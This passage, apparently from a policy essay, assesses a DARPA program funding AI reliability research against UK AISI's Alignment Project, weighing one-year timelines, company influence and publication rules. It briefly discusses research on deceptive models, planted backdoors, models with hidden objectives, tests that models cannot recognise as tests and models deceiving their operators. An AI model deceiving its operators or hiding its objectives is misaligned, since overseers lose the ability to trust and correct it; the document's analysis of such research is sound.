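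Research on deceptive models would be equally useful under either name, but calling it reliability research may also have political advantages. President Trump has called fears that AI will destroy humanity a hoax, so a program about dependable equipment is easier to defend than one about runaway machines.

Britain has funded alignment research more directly. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announces the first projects under a scheme called the Alignment Project, with total funding of £27 million. The institute warns that methods that work for today's models may not work for future ones. This shows that a government body concerned with security can fund alignment research openly, although the institute belongs to a science ministry and has no troops of its own who would use the results.

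### What a one-year project favours

Sceptics can reply that an agenda is only a list of what DARPA would accept. Each university may submit one proposal per round, on one challenge. If DARPA funds five projects, at least four of the nine challenges will get no funding, and those could easily be the hardest.

The timetable makes this more likely, because winning teams must demonstrate their results to the council after 12 months. Suppose one proposal has an 80% chance of producing a modest tool worth 1 unit, and another has a 2% chance of producing a breakthrough worth 100. The breakthrough project has the higher expected value (2 units against 0.8), but there is a 98% chance that its team will have no breakthrough to demonstrate. A professor with students to support might sensibly propose the modest tool.

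DARPA tolerates failure more than most funders and describes these projects as high-risk and high-reward, so its council may choose the breakthrough anyway. But some problems also lack a clear measure of success. Teams in the TrojAI program could count how many planted backdoors they found, whereas a team looking for deception that a model learned by itself has no known answers to check its findings against, so its work is harder to demonstrate after a year.

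The AI companies' role also raises doubts. DARPA tells them that AI Forge can expand their "national security credibility" and let them help shape how the government will verify the next generation of AI. The program needs their knowledge because they build the models, but a company has little reason to recommend research that might show its next model is too dangerous to build. The program's basic hypothesis is also that the research will speed up adoption.

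Each reading can be right about different parts of the agenda. Tests that models cannot recognise as tests are useful to soldiers now and to catastrophic-risk researchers later, so they have a good chance of being funded. Research on supervising systems more capable than their overseers is more likely to go unfunded, because no agency needs a complete answer within a year. The question of when not to build is not on the list, so nobody can apply for money to study it.

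### Signs to watch for

The list of winning projects, once published, will be the first real evidence of whether the program covers catastrophic risk. Projects on controlling automated research, or on deception that nobody planted in the model, would suggest that it does. If nearly all the money went to work on poisoned data, attacks by outsiders and better explanations, the program would still be worthwhile, but mostly as security and reliability engineering.

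DARPA's criteria for success will reveal more about the program than the titles will. In its June guide, DARPA said it would judge the program by new techniques and by a lasting partnership with shared tools, standards and benchmarks. None of these shows that a model has become less likely to deceive its operators. A stricter measure would have one team train models with hidden objectives and another try to find those objectives without knowing what to look for. An even stricter measure would compare a test's predictions about a model with how that model later behaved in service.

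Publication matters because most of the people who could use these results work outside the Pentagon. The rules are encouraging, since the work must qualify as fundamental research and GovSignals says teams should release it under open-source licences. But DARPA also asked universities whether they could handle classified work, and mentioned publication restrictions as a contract term that might slow them down. Outsiders should also look for published failures, because a program that reported only its successes would make alignment seem closer to solved than it is.

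It will also matter whether DARPA extends difficult projects beyond their first year. Researchers needed decades to get from early security proofs to a protected helicopter, and a team that makes partial progress on supervising a superhuman system will need more than 12 months.

The most convincing evidence of whether a reliability program covers catastrophic risk would be what officials outside the program do with its findings. A project may find that a model the Pentagon wants is deceptive, or that nobody can tell whether it is. Officials could then delay the model, restrict it, or deploy it within 30 days as planned.
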